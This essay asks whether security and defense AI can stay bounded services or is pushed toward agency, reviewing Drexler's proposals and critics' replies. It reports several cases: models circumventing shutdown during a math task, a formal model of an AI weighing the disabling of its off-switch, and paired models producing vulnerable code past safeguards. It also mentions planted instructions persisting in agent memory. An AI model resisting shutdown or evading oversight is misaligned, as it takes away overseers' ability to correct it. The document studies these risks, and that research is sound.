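# Whether security and defense work can be done by bounded AI services without agency

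## Bounded services, agents and what defense demands

Defensive AI is software that helps protect people, computers, buildings or territory from deliberate attack. It ranges from programs that watch a company's network for break-ins to systems that aim and fire guns at incoming missiles. This work differs from translating documents or forecasting the weather because it has an opponent, such as a burglar, a hacker or an enemy commander, who studies the defense and attacks its weak points.

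Some researchers who worry about advanced AI hope to keep it safe by limiting each system to a set job, after which it stops. Defense looks like a hard case for this approach because an intelligent attacker may strike at any time and with a new method, and a system that can cope with this seems to need few limits. Whether it does depends on what the limits are.

### Services and agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that highly capable AI could be a large collection of services and need not be a single artificial mind. Each of these bounded services would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", meaning a limited result on a set task, with limits on resources and time. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text.

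The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the dispute back to the 1970s and find that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses a language model's control over its own process and use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collected seven definitions from computer science. The widest covers anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, which would include a burglar alarm. Others also require persistence over time and the pursuit of goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, uses a stricter definition and includes only systems that can pursue high-level objectives, such as making money, through long-term planning.

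Here, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own actions over time to pursue a goal. A goal-directed system selects actions for their expected effect on an outcome it is pursuing.

A service may act on the world without meeting that definition. Drexler counts perception, planning and guidance inside a self-driving car as services, although the car moves through traffic and can kill someone. A service may also have broad knowledge. Good translation requires some understanding of chemistry, history, sport and human motives, and a system could have all of that and still only translate.

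Economists use "rational agent" in a weaker sense, for anything whose choices fit one consistent scoring of outcomes. Drexler points out that a system that acts only once passes this test automatically, because it has no second choice that could conflict with the first. So does a system that does nothing. A service can therefore count as a rational agent in this sense without having any long-term aims.

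### Six limits that come apart

"Bounded" covers at least six limits, including limits on task and duration. A task limit sets the kind of work a service does, such as translating text or flagging suspicious logins. A duration limit sets how long a run lasts. An operator can start a program on demand and end it when the job is done, whereas an animal has to exist continuously.

The limit on memory determines what one run passes on to the next. A developer can use the same fixed program on a thousand cases and give it no record of the earlier ones. Learning then happens separately, when the developer pools data from many copies, trains a better version and installs it. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that this separation always holds, because a trained system with access to an external memory might do its own planning after training ends.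 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise treat memory as one of the additions that let a system pursue longer goals.

Resources include computing power, money and information. Limits on information are useful because they carry through a whole chain of systems. As Drexler notes, a component cannot pass on information it does not have.

The limit on authority concerns what a system may do without asking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything within a system's reach, meaning its tools, its permissions and the other systems it can talk to. Standing authority is permission to act on the world at any time without approval for each act. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An operating envelope is the set of preset limits on place,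 time, target type and action within which an automatic system may act. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six-level scale of autonomy makes a similar distinction between level 3, where a system does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and level 4, where it does everything alone in certain circumstances and has human oversight in others.

The last limit is on the goal, meaning whatever the system optimizes. The goal "translate this sentence" is finished once the sentence is translated, but "keep this network safe" has no end point and covers anything that could ever affect the network.

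Ordinary security arrangements show how separately these limits vary.

| Limit | Burglar alarm | Hired guard | Police force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect an opened door | Protect one building | Prevent and investigate crime of all kinds |
| Duration | Years without a break | One shift | Permanent |
| Memory | None | Recollection of past shifts | Decades of files |
| Resources | A battery and a bell | A radio and a flashlight | Budget, vehicles, laboratories, staff |
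| Authority | Standing, to make a noise | Standing, to challenge visitors and lock doors | Standing, to search, arrest and use force within the law |
| Goal | None; a switch trips a bell | A quiet night in one building | Public safety, with no end date |

An alarm runs day and night and has permission to act without asking, but nobody would call it an agent in the risky sense. A night guard is an agent, with a goal and a memory, but stops work in the morning. Constant operation and standing permission to act are therefore weak evidence of agency.

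AI systems vary in the same uneven way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored several of them from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, on autonomy (4 to 2) and on power to affect its surroundings (4 to 2), but lower on generality, the range of different work a system can do (2 to 3).

### Why limits were thought to give safety

This worry rests on instrumental convergence, an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent. Whatever an agent's final goal, it is usually more likely to achieve it if it continues to exist, keeps that goal intact, becomes more capable and controls more resources. A capable agent would therefore tend to seek these things and avoid being shut down. Drexler replied that the argument covers agents whose goals concern the future, and that many useful systems have no such goals. A translation system gains nothing by continuing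 to run after it has translated a sentence. Gathering resources would slow the job down, and developers who train for speed and efficiency will tend to eliminate that behavior.

A simple model gives some idea of how much the time horizon matters. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns a reward *r* at every time step, while humans have a probability *p* of switching it off at each step. The AI can pay a one-time cost *C* to disable the off-switch for good. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's, so an AI with γ near 1 is far-sighted. Its net gain from disabling the switch is

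Δ = −*C* + γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The middle term is the value of rewards that nobody can interrupt, which start one step late because the takeover uses up the first step. The last term is the value of carrying on under human control. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. With γ at 0.99, the AI gains about 49*r* − *C*, so it benefits from a takeover if *C* is less than about 49 steps' reward. With γ at 0.5, it loses about one step's reward even if *C* is zero. When *C* is zero, the AI breaks even at a γ of about 0.91. The model overstates the incentive because it assumes that every takeover succeeds, and a short-sighted AI only approximates one whose task really ends. Still, the model supports Drexler's claim about which systems have something to gain.

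Philosophers dispute how much the original argument proves even about agents without limits. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, so self-preservation could serve one goal and damage the others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a theorem by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off their options. It objects that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also take resources at others' expense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents would pursue power, but expects it to predict behavior best where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. If so, limits on resources and authority matter for safety, as do limits on goals.

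A bounded task doesn't guarantee good behavior either. Shah qualified Drexler's argument, saying that a service will lack these subgoals unless they help with the task before time runs out. Thorstad describes a test in which something like this seems to have happened. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a short list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. A separate team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad cautions against inferring much from one study of one harmless task, and the effect of clearer instructions suggests confusion more than ambition,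 but the behavior did appear in a short, bounded task.

Services that make plans raise a different problem. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a bounded service, told to plan a cure for cancer, could not return a plan that involves deceiving people who might stop it. Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals might be in the plan instead of the planner. He thought they would be easier to deal with there, though he could not say exactly why. Drexler also grants that people could combine services into a full agent, and that competitive pressure could produce unintended agent-like behavior.

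### The four demands of defense

Defense seems to ask for four things that a translation service can do without, and each puts pressure on particular limits.

The defender has to model an opponent. Prediction alone is an ordinary service, and Drexler's examples include a fixed function that takes an agent and its situation and returns the agent's likely next action. The difficulty arises when the opponent knows about the function, because the defender must then choose moves with the opponent's replies in mind. That looks like planning toward an outcome, which makes the limit on goals hard to keep.

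The defender also has to keep constant watch because the attacker chooses when to strike, which makes it harder to limit how long a service runs. When attacks move faster than a person can approve a response, it also becomes harder to limit the service's authority. Drexler expects competition to push tactical decisions, the fast choices within a set plan, toward machines. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, the slower choices about the plan and its limits, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get.

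The need to adapt mainly affects whether a defense should keep memory between runs. Attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, and a defense that starts every run afresh can fail against the same method repeatedly until someone installs a better version. If developers can update the system in an hour, it may not need to learn from its own runs, but the case for letting it learn is much stronger if an update takes a month.

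A defensive service is harder to keep limited in task and resources when it covers several domains. An intruder might send a forged e-mail, use a stolen password and then reach the controls of a water plant. A single system that guards e-mail, logins and plant controls needs more information and access than one that guards only one of them. The alternative is decomposition, which splits a broad job into narrow tasks done by separate systems or people. Decomposition can miss an attack because each system or person may observe only a fragment that looks harmless.

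For each demand, the question is which of the six limits, if any, a defender must remove to meet it. An alarm that runs all year has lost only its limit on duration, which makes it little less safe. A demand that required an open-ended goal would reduce safety far more, because the argument that services are safe rests mainly on their having no such goal. Losing several limits together, such as those on memory, resources and authority, could be nearly as bad. Some writers hold that defense pushes systems to lose limits in these ways, while Drexler holds that bounded services can provide security.

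Each kind of evidence has limits. Conceptual arguments can establish that a bounded defense is possible, but not that it would be good enough. Game theory gives exact answers about opponents who fit its assumptions, and field trials show how well it works against some who may not. Competitions and laboratory tests allow careful measurement, but under rules that a real attacker would ignore. Deployed weapons and security teams have faced real attackers, but their record is a poor guide to opponents more capable than any they have faced. Failure reports explain particular accidents but do not show how often such accidents happen. Exercises about threats that have not yet occurred, such as an AI that copies itself out of control, can expose gaps in a plan but cannot test it against the real threat.

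## Drexler's argument that bounded services can provide security

The fullest case for bounded defense is a conceptual argument that takes up only a few pages of Drexler's 2019 report. It considers a worst-case opponent, an AI agent more capable than any person that has unintended goals, gathers power, and tries to take over the world by physical means. Drexler accepts that somebody may build such an agent, but he argues that a well-prepared world could coexist with it, and that AI services could both prepare that world and defend it.

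The argument has four premises. Services that outperform people can exist before agents that do, because automated AI research produces tools for particular jobs. People can use those services to strengthen defenses. If they start before any hostile agent exists, they can build a very large advantage unopposed. Defenses with that advantage can restrain hostile agents, whatever those agents want.

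Bostrom had described "superpowers", such as hacking and strategic planning, that would let a superintelligent agent dominate. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a hacking superpower only if its skill substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so the same agent has no such power in a world full of equally skilled defensive services. Drexler also supposes that the defenders could have as large a lead as they liked in analysis, intelligence and equipment, so they would not have to outwit the attacker on equal terms.

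### Preparing the defense

In Drexler's proposal, preparation starts with a design contest in which a red team of AI services invents attacks, a blue team invents defenses, and physical simulations test them against each other. The simulations would resolve every uncertainty about quality in the attackers' favor, for instance by assuming their weapons work better than anyone expects, but would give the defenders far greater quantities of everything. A defense passes if it blocks the attacks under those conditions with an ample margin of safety.

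Each contest is a bounded task that ends with a design, and the services taking part need no authority to act outside the simulation. The difficulty is covering every attack that matters. Drexler says a thorough search would need a good approximation to what Bostrom calls technological completion, the point at which people have worked out every important capability that technology could provide. If the contest falls short of that, someone has to run it again whenever a new technology appears.

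Scott Alexander raised a related doubt in his review of the report, *Book Review* (2019). Some defensive jobs, such as planning for a nuclear attack, have few past examples for a system to learn from, and people do them using common sense drawn from many fields. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such work needs broad knowledge and perhaps new kinds of AI, but still considers it a service. Simulated contests would supply some of the missing examples, but they would help much less against an attacker who bribes or persuades the guards, which is hard to represent in a physical simulation.

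The winning designs then have to be built and put in place before anyone needs them. Construction also ends, apart from maintenance, and its main requirement is scale. In his December 2024 essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler argued that a defender with an enormous surplus could win even with technology that favors the attacker. People who ask whether a technology favors attack or defense, he argued, assume that both sides deploy it in similar amounts. This approach requires the defender to control most of the relevant resources, or to have the cooperation of whoever does.

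### Keeping watch

Surveillance and physical protection are ongoing tasks. Drexler wants surveillance to collect enough information to establish reliable upper limits on the physical capabilities of anyone who might be untrustworthy. The defender would then need an inventory of what an intelligent opponent has, rather than a model of its thinking to predict what it intends. For example, if a group has no means of making DNA, the defender need not guess whether it wants to make a virus. However, the inventory has to cover a great deal, and it will not reveal a plan to break into a computer network.

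Such monitoring has no limit on duration and makes it hard to limit information. Drexler returned to the information problem in *Security without Dystopia*, a July 2024 essay on "structured transparency", meaning rules built into a monitoring system that govern who can learn what. AI systems inside a sealed boundary could search rich data and follow any clue, but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators would get a limited number of queries, each tied to a case, and strong evidence would allow more, much as a court issues a subpoena. Drexler's precedents include the arms-control agreements under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, with limits on how often and how they could do so. Those inspections covered known sites belonging to two governments, a far smaller task than tracking everyone who might be dangerous. Drexler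 concedes that larger systems would be more complex, have more points open to attack and need to earn people's trust.

The limit on authority is hardest to keep for physical measures, because something has to stop an attack when surveillance finds one. Drexler thinks crude measures might need strong interventions or strict limits on what people may own, while well-designed ones could be milder. The 2019 report gives no example, but in his May 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it had begun, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism. He bases this on what he calls a truism, that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and admits that so much power to intervene suggests dystopian prospects.

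The truism is nearly empty as a general claim because all the difficulty lies in the condition "properly positioned". The gene synthesis example is more persuasive because the job is specific. A system that blocks the production of dangerous sequences could run for years with standing authority and still have a narrow operating envelope.

### Fast decisions and slow ones

Somebody must set that envelope and change it when circumstances change. Drexler relies here on a distinction between tactical decisions, where the need for speed favors machines, and strategic ones, which people can keep. His tactical examples are missile guidance, defensive missile launches and financial trading, where a side that refuses to act at machine speed may lose. His main strategic example is American nuclear policy. Planners have revised it over decades, yet it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike,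 so a fast response does not require a fast decision about what the response should be.

People can also benefit from a machine's judgment without handing over the choice, because a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options. In a 2018 talk, Drexler deliberately chose warfare to illustrate this. The system would offer high-quality plans with different trade-offs between the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion, and a commander would weigh them.

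The report proposes using the Pareto criterion to draw up the list of options. A planner discards an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Suppose plan A destroys 80% of an enemy's missile launchers and kills 10 civilians, plan B destroys 80% and kills 40, and plan C destroys 95% and kills 40. The planner can drop B, because A is as effective and kills fewer people. Choosing between A and C requires deciding how many civilian lives the extra launchers are worth, so the commander makes that choice, and the planner doesn't have to steer the commander toward either plan.

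Drexler thinks surprises would rarely require a large, unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed, especially if leaders had already used excellent advice. Under time pressure, a leader could scan the options and make a quick gut choice. A strategy approved in advance could also allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. He expects senior officials to keep their authority, because handing ever higher decisions to AI adds more risk and less benefit at each step.

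The emergency provisions are the weak part of this answer. A leader who has seconds to pick from a machine-written list has little control over the result. A strategy that allows great flexibility in a crisis may leave strategic decisions to machines when the stakes are highest. The argument is much stronger for slow-moving threats, where people have months to compare plans and can reverse a bad choice.

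### Security without a single goal

Drexler argues that AI can help people design and carry out security policies, even worldwide ones, without any agent that maximizes a utility function, which scores how good each possible state of the world is. A policy can be a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. The people who choose the rule have an outcome in mind, but a system that follows it does not need to compare possible futures and pick the best.

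Drexler contrasts this with a proposal in which one very powerful agent, given human values, takes control and improves the world. He thinks nobody could define human values in a way that most people would accept, or build a system that they would trust with the job. Powerful states would also try to stop it. Physical security requires agreement on much less, although governments would still have to agree on what counts as a threat.

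The services might cooperate against their users. To prevent this, Drexler would give them opposed roles, so that some propose plans while others compete to find the flaws. The systems would differ in knowledge and abilities, and the critics would keep no memory of past dealings on which to build cooperation. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his essays, he concludes that such an arrangement can be trustworthy even if no single component is. The design has no track record with systems as capable as the ones he has in mind.

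The best example of defense without agency is software with mathematically proven security. Drexler cites seL4, a small operating-system core that comes with such proofs. The proofs cover every input an attacker could send, including inputs nobody has thought of. The defender doesn't need to model the attacker, watch constantly for that class of attack, or have authority to strike back. Drexler calls the guarantees "unhackable", which is too strong, because a proof holds only for the properties it specifies and under the assumptions it makes. It won't stop a thief who has a valid password or make up for faulty hardware. For the properties it does cover, though, the proof removes the need to adapt. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to make such software common by writing code and proof together.

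### Where would the head start come from?

The third premise, unopposed preparation, has drawn the most damaging criticism. In the discussion under Shah's summary of the report, Wei Dai argued that once powerful services existed, somebody could connect several of them into an agent or use them to design one. Powerful agents would then appear at almost the same time as powerful services, leaving no time to prepare unopposed. Drexler had argued that services *can* come first, which is weaker than saying that they will come first by a useful margin. He had also argued that agents offer no compelling value over services, but Dai thought the chance to take over the world before the defenses were ready would motivate many people to build agents.

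Shah suggested that Drexler would deny that an agent could take over, because it would not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai answered that ordinary policing would then be enough, and Drexler would have had no reason to plan a special defense against agents. Shah also replied that existing methods produced systems that optimize over limited periods, and that nobody knew how to get very long-term planning out of them. He added that trial-and-error training in a sufficiently complex simulated world might produce a long-term planner, because planning would be useful there. Dai asked why this breakthrough should come later than the others that Drexler's services would need. Shah eventually agreed that the point was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Another participant thought a head start for services was plausible if responsible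 organizations led by a wide margin, but called that assumption one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

The report offers some support to both sides. Drexler grants that people could build agents out of services, but he also expects any one system to be weaker than the rest of the world's AI combined. On that view, defenders would not need a long head start if they kept most of the computing power and equipment and used them for defense.

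Events since 2019 have mostly supported Dai's view. Agents have arrived alongside services, as the deployed systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* show. These are not the superintelligent agents in the argument, and a gap between services and agents could still open at that level. Drexler made a partial concession in a 2023 review of his report, after large language models had transformed the field. He skipped the chapters on security but wrote that general agents now seemed easier to achieve than he had thought, and that they seemed likely to be developed even though services had reduced their value.

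### What Drexler left open and what he added

Drexler describes his 2019 proposal as an abstract sketch of a process and an objective. He leaves open who would set the security policies and enforce them, how to entrench a constitutional order, and how many different systems of law could coexist within it. He also does not explain how the world would reach this arrangement, beyond hoping that the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors might align.

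His later essays deal mostly with that transition, and they no longer describe preparation as unopposed. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* describes a "late pivot", in which rival states keep competing at first while analysts draw up plans for defensive systems that each side could verify. Governments turn to those plans when the risks of the race become alarming enough. The change could take years, or months if AI progress is very fast.

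*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, from May 2025, gives the order in which Drexler expects the necessary capabilities to arrive. Provably secure software comes first because AI is improving quickly at coding and proving theorems. Structured transparency comes second because it depends on trustworthy software. Greatly expanded manufacturing and the ability to deploy new systems at scale come next. Overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive systems come last because they depend on everything else. This makes Dai's objection harder to answer, since the physical defenses that should be in place before hostile agents exist are at the end of Drexler's list. Faster progress could shorten the sequence but, on his account, would not change the order.

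In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler tries to show why rivals would agree to the pivot. He assigns illustrative payoffs to two great powers. If both cooperate on defense, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, either might end up with 100 or −100. With these payoffs, a state in a two-sided race would need a better than 97.5% chance of winning for the race to have a higher expected payoff than mutual cooperation.

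Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but under his payoffs a state that expects its rival to cooperate still gains five points by seeking domination. A state that cooperates while its rival seeks domination is certain to lose 100 points. The agreement can hold only if verification catches cheating early enough for the other side to respond, so that the cheater faces a dangerous race instead of a sure win. Even if all the defensive services are bounded, the security they provide would still depend on governments building that verification and trusting its results.

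## The argument that defense pushes systems toward agency

Several of Drexler's critics doubt that bounded defensive services could cope with attackers, even if governments agreed to rely on them. They argue that an attacker who uses agents will act and learn faster than a collection of limited services, so defenders will drop one limit after another to keep up.

### Could an AI police force be a service?

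In the discussion under Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risks, objected that Drexler offered only a local solution. Services might be safe themselves, but they would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous agent. Turchin wrote that people could try to run an "AI police" as a service, but that it might be less effective than a police force of agents. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) uses the same distinction between local and global solutions to sort safety proposals.

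Wei Dai thought Turchin was probably right, because a service is bounded by definition and an agent is not. Shah replied that monitoring surveillance data for broken rules is a bounded task, and that bounded systems already do some of it. Dai asked who would deal with the threats that surveillance missed. Shah admitted that this part of police work was less clear, but he was still optimistic because he thought designers could split a job that seems to require goal-directed agency, such as "be the police", into subtasks that "no longer look agential". That approach depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that people can break hard intellectual work into small, nearly independent pieces.

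Shah did not list the subtasks. Some are easy to identify, such as checking a number plate or comparing fingerprints. Deciding which suspects to pursue, and when to drop one for another, is harder to treat as a separate subtask because it depends on how the whole case is going.

Turchin has also argued for a limited police force. *Narrow AI Nanny* assumes that nobody can build a safe self-improving superintelligence, and proposes a worldwide system of narrow AI, including predictive policing, to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. A less effective police force may be acceptable if a more effective one would itself be dangerous.

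### Why agents might win

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the competitive argument at length. In the essay, a tool AI only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action. Branwen thinks such tools will lose to agents on speed and intelligence.

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the time taken by the other steps in a process limits how much speeding up one step can help. If software takes one minute to spot an intrusion and an analyst takes nine minutes to approve a response, perfect software would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, while removing the analyst would cut it to one. Branwen expects military competition to push people out of such decisions, and adds that people become poor at checking machines' work as the machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play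 as teams, human mistakes as trivial as a misclick increasingly decided games from about 2007.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more efficiently when it chooses its own actions. It can pick the most useful examples or decide how long to work on a hard case. On one toy problem, choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error rate ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Ignoring constant factors, an error rate of 1% would then take fewer than ten examples instead of 100. Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match any tool when action is useless and beat it when action helps.

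Much of this evidence concerns a mild kind of agency. Branwen counts a program's choice of which part of a picture to examine closely as an action, and a malware scanner could make such choices while keeping all its limits. The argument about speed supports letting a system act within set limits without waiting for approval, which does not require an open-ended goal. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. This is a demanding assumption in security, because an attacker can create the situations in which action does harm. If a system locks any account after five wrong passwords, an attacker can lock out the whole company by typing wrong passwords, whereas a tool that only reported the failures would leave everyone able to work.

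Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS*, a critique of Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo doubts that much complex work divides neatly. While writing the critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how several services would share that understanding. He also expects systems to do better when training shapes the connections between their parts than when people limit those connections to ones they can understand.

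Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo imagines an overseer service that assigns work to the others. To carry out complicated plans, it would need broad knowledge and the ability to run for a long time. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case the two would disagree about how well such a design could compete.

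Ngo also expects companies to remove people who add nothing. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and may give the system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Similarly, an organization whose head of security approves every recommendation an AI makes may abolish the post and tell the system to keep the network safe.

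In the discussion under Shah's summary, Peter McCluskey described a more gradual shift toward agency. He imagined owning a chain of pizza restaurants. With a few hundred employees he could still control every policy, though it would take most of his attention. With thousands he would have to let others decide whom to hire and how to train them, and the company would become slightly agent-like. He could keep it safe by capping what it spent on long-term development. As an investor in many companies he would control even less, and would mostly reward profit. McCluskey expects the effort of supervising AI to tempt people to delegate in a similar way. Even so, he thinks service-like systems will reach human level months to a decade before AI with broad goals.

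Ngo and McCluskey argue from analogy and from general trends in machine learning, and neither tests a defensive system. They argue persuasively that there is pressure to remove human approval and widen the range of tasks, but they say less about why a defender would need a system with an open-ended goal, except that setting one saves effort.

### Testing the four demands

A service that predicts an opponent needs no aim beyond accuracy. It can read the records of past break-ins and name the three computers an intruder will probably try next. Prediction is harder to separate from agency when developers score the service on events that its own forecasts have influenced. If guards go wherever the service predicts trouble, it could earn a higher score by making forecasts that push intruders into predictable places. Branwen makes a related point about Google Maps, which only recommends routes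 but changes the traffic because drivers follow them. Developers can avoid this feedback by training the service on events from before it was introduced, but the data will then be out of date.

A detailed forecast of an attack can also be used to carry it out. Branwen considered the danger of hidden planning inside tools mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. A service that predicts an intruder's next command produces that command, and anyone who connects its output to a network has made an automated intruder.

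A service can provide constant monitoring by running a short task repeatedly. It might inspect one minute of network traffic, return a verdict and stop, with the operator starting a new run every minute. This fails against an intruder who takes one small step a week, because no single run contains enough evidence. The usual fix is a record that each run reads and updates, but if the record can hold enough information, the separate runs effectively become one long run. A table of failed logins for each account is fairly safe because it can't store a plan. Free-form notes are riskier because they can store plans, as well as instructions planted by an attacker.

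In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2025) describe a trade-off for systems built on language models. If a model starts each run afresh, the same trick can work on it again, but if it keeps its history, it also keeps whatever the attacker put there. A summary of the history may still contain the planted instruction.

Adaptation can happen in a separate update step. McCluskey suggested this design for high-speed trading. The software would do all its learning before deployment, with people involved in the strategic choices, and would then only react to patterns in numbers. But if a new attack does its damage in 20 minutes and an update takes a day, the defender has to rely on general measures, such as disconnecting any machine that behaves strangely.

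Automating the update would close the gap, but the software would then change the defense based on its results without human review. The choice of score would be critical, because software that keeps whichever version reports the fewest break-ins will favor detectors that miss them.

Combining services can provide breadth, and combinations can do things that none of their parts can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which models were asked to produce vulnerable code. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and a weaker model without working safeguards succeeded 43% of the time when working together. The experiment concerned misuse, but defenders can also divide work among models.

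### An intruder in three domains

Suppose an intruder sends a forged e-mail, logs in with a stolen password and then changes a setting in a water plant. Separate services monitor e-mail, logins and plant settings. Before any evidence arrives, the odds of an intrusion are 1 to 10,000. Each step is 20 times as likely to appear with an intrusion as without one.

Under Bayes' rule, each observed step multiplies the odds by 20. A service that sees one step gets odds of 20 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%. Pooling all three steps multiplies the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, giving 8,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 44%.

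| Steps pooled | Odds of intrusion | Probability | Responding pays if a missed intrusion costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 to 1 | 0.2% | 500 times a false alarm |
| 2 | 0.04 to 1 | 3.8% | 25 times a false alarm |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% | 1.25 times a false alarm |

A service working alone would raise mostly false alarms because of the base-rate problem that affects single alerts in general. The combined evidence from all three services is good reason to respond, so the defense has to share information across domains. The system that shares it needs no goals. On a logarithmic scale, it starts at −4 and adds 1.3 three times to reach about −0.1. It needs only the three scores and some way to tell that they concern the same intruder, so it never has to read the e-mails or control the plant.

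The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, both during an intrusion and in its absence. Innocent events often violate this assumption. A contractor starting a new job may send an unfamiliar e-mail, log in from a new place and change plant settings in one morning. Suppose that, because contractors so often do all three, each step after the first is only three times likelier under an intrusion. The odds are then 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 to 10,000, a probability of about 1.8%, so the original calculation overstated the probability 25-fold.

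Adding scores can also miss an intrusion. If a technician's account logs in while the technician is on vacation, one service scores the login as normal and another scores the vacation as normal, so the sum is zero. Ngo's doubt about dividing complex tasks applies here, because only a system that reads both records can detect the conflict. The remedy is to give one service more information, which loosens a limit that matters for safety, though the service's goal can stay just as narrow.

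### When the loop is the agent

Services that each meet one demand of defense without agency can still form an agent when combined. For example, a defense might use a detector that checks the network every minute, a planner that ranks possible responses by how much damage each should prevent, and an executor with standing authority to carry out the best one. Each service does a short task and stops, but together they choose and carry out actions over time in pursuit of a goal, which makes the combined system an agent.

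Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, prove that the two parts of a common learning design can together behave like a single agent with a goal that neither part has. One part, the "actor", chooses an action *a*, which changes the state of the world and produces a reward *r*. The other, the "critic", predicts the reward with a function, *y* = *q*(*a*). The actor tries to maximize *y*, and the critic tries to minimize the gap between *y* and *r*. Neither tries to maximize *r*, but if the critic predicts well, the action with the highest prediction also has the highest reward, so the pair behaves like an agent that maximizes *r*. That agent has an incentive to influence the state of the world, which analyzing the parts separately does not reveal.

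A defense could easily have this structure, with one service estimating the damage from each possible response and another choosing the response with the lowest estimate. An inspector who approved each service separately could miss the goal the two pursued together.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is not an agent, except in a trivial sense, if every part keeps a fixed rule however the rest of the system changes and the description of the group loses no information about its inputs. A defense made of frozen services could meet these conditions. The proof no longer covers it once developers retrain the services in response to results, so the separate update step that keeps each service bounded may help make the larger system an agent. The test is not decisive, because a frozen language model can follow a fixed rule and still revise its plans as it reads new information.

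How well a group can be modeled as a single agent also depends on how its members' choices are combined. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels, then tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with a simple baseline, this cut the prediction error by 95% under one voting method and 89% under another, but raised it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

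Researchers disagree about how dangerous such combinations are. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) judges agency by whether a system acts toward a goal, models outcomes and adapts when its actions start to have different effects, and argues that simple parts can produce a highly agentic whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that the first AI with general human abilities may be a patchwork of less capable agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses Drexler's services directly and warns that combining narrow systems could remove the safety that comes from their narrow domains, short planning and lack of memory. It adds that parts that rely on each other might act together to preserve themselves. It also calls these concerns speculative and, as of early 2025, reports no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

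Others think the loop's structure preserves much of the safety. When Wei Dai raised the possibility of connecting a planning service to an executing service, Shah answered that the pair's goal depends on what someone asks the planner to do, and that people can inspect the plan before the executing service carries it out. An integrated agent might not produce a plan to inspect. Cal Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes current AI agents as a simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step.

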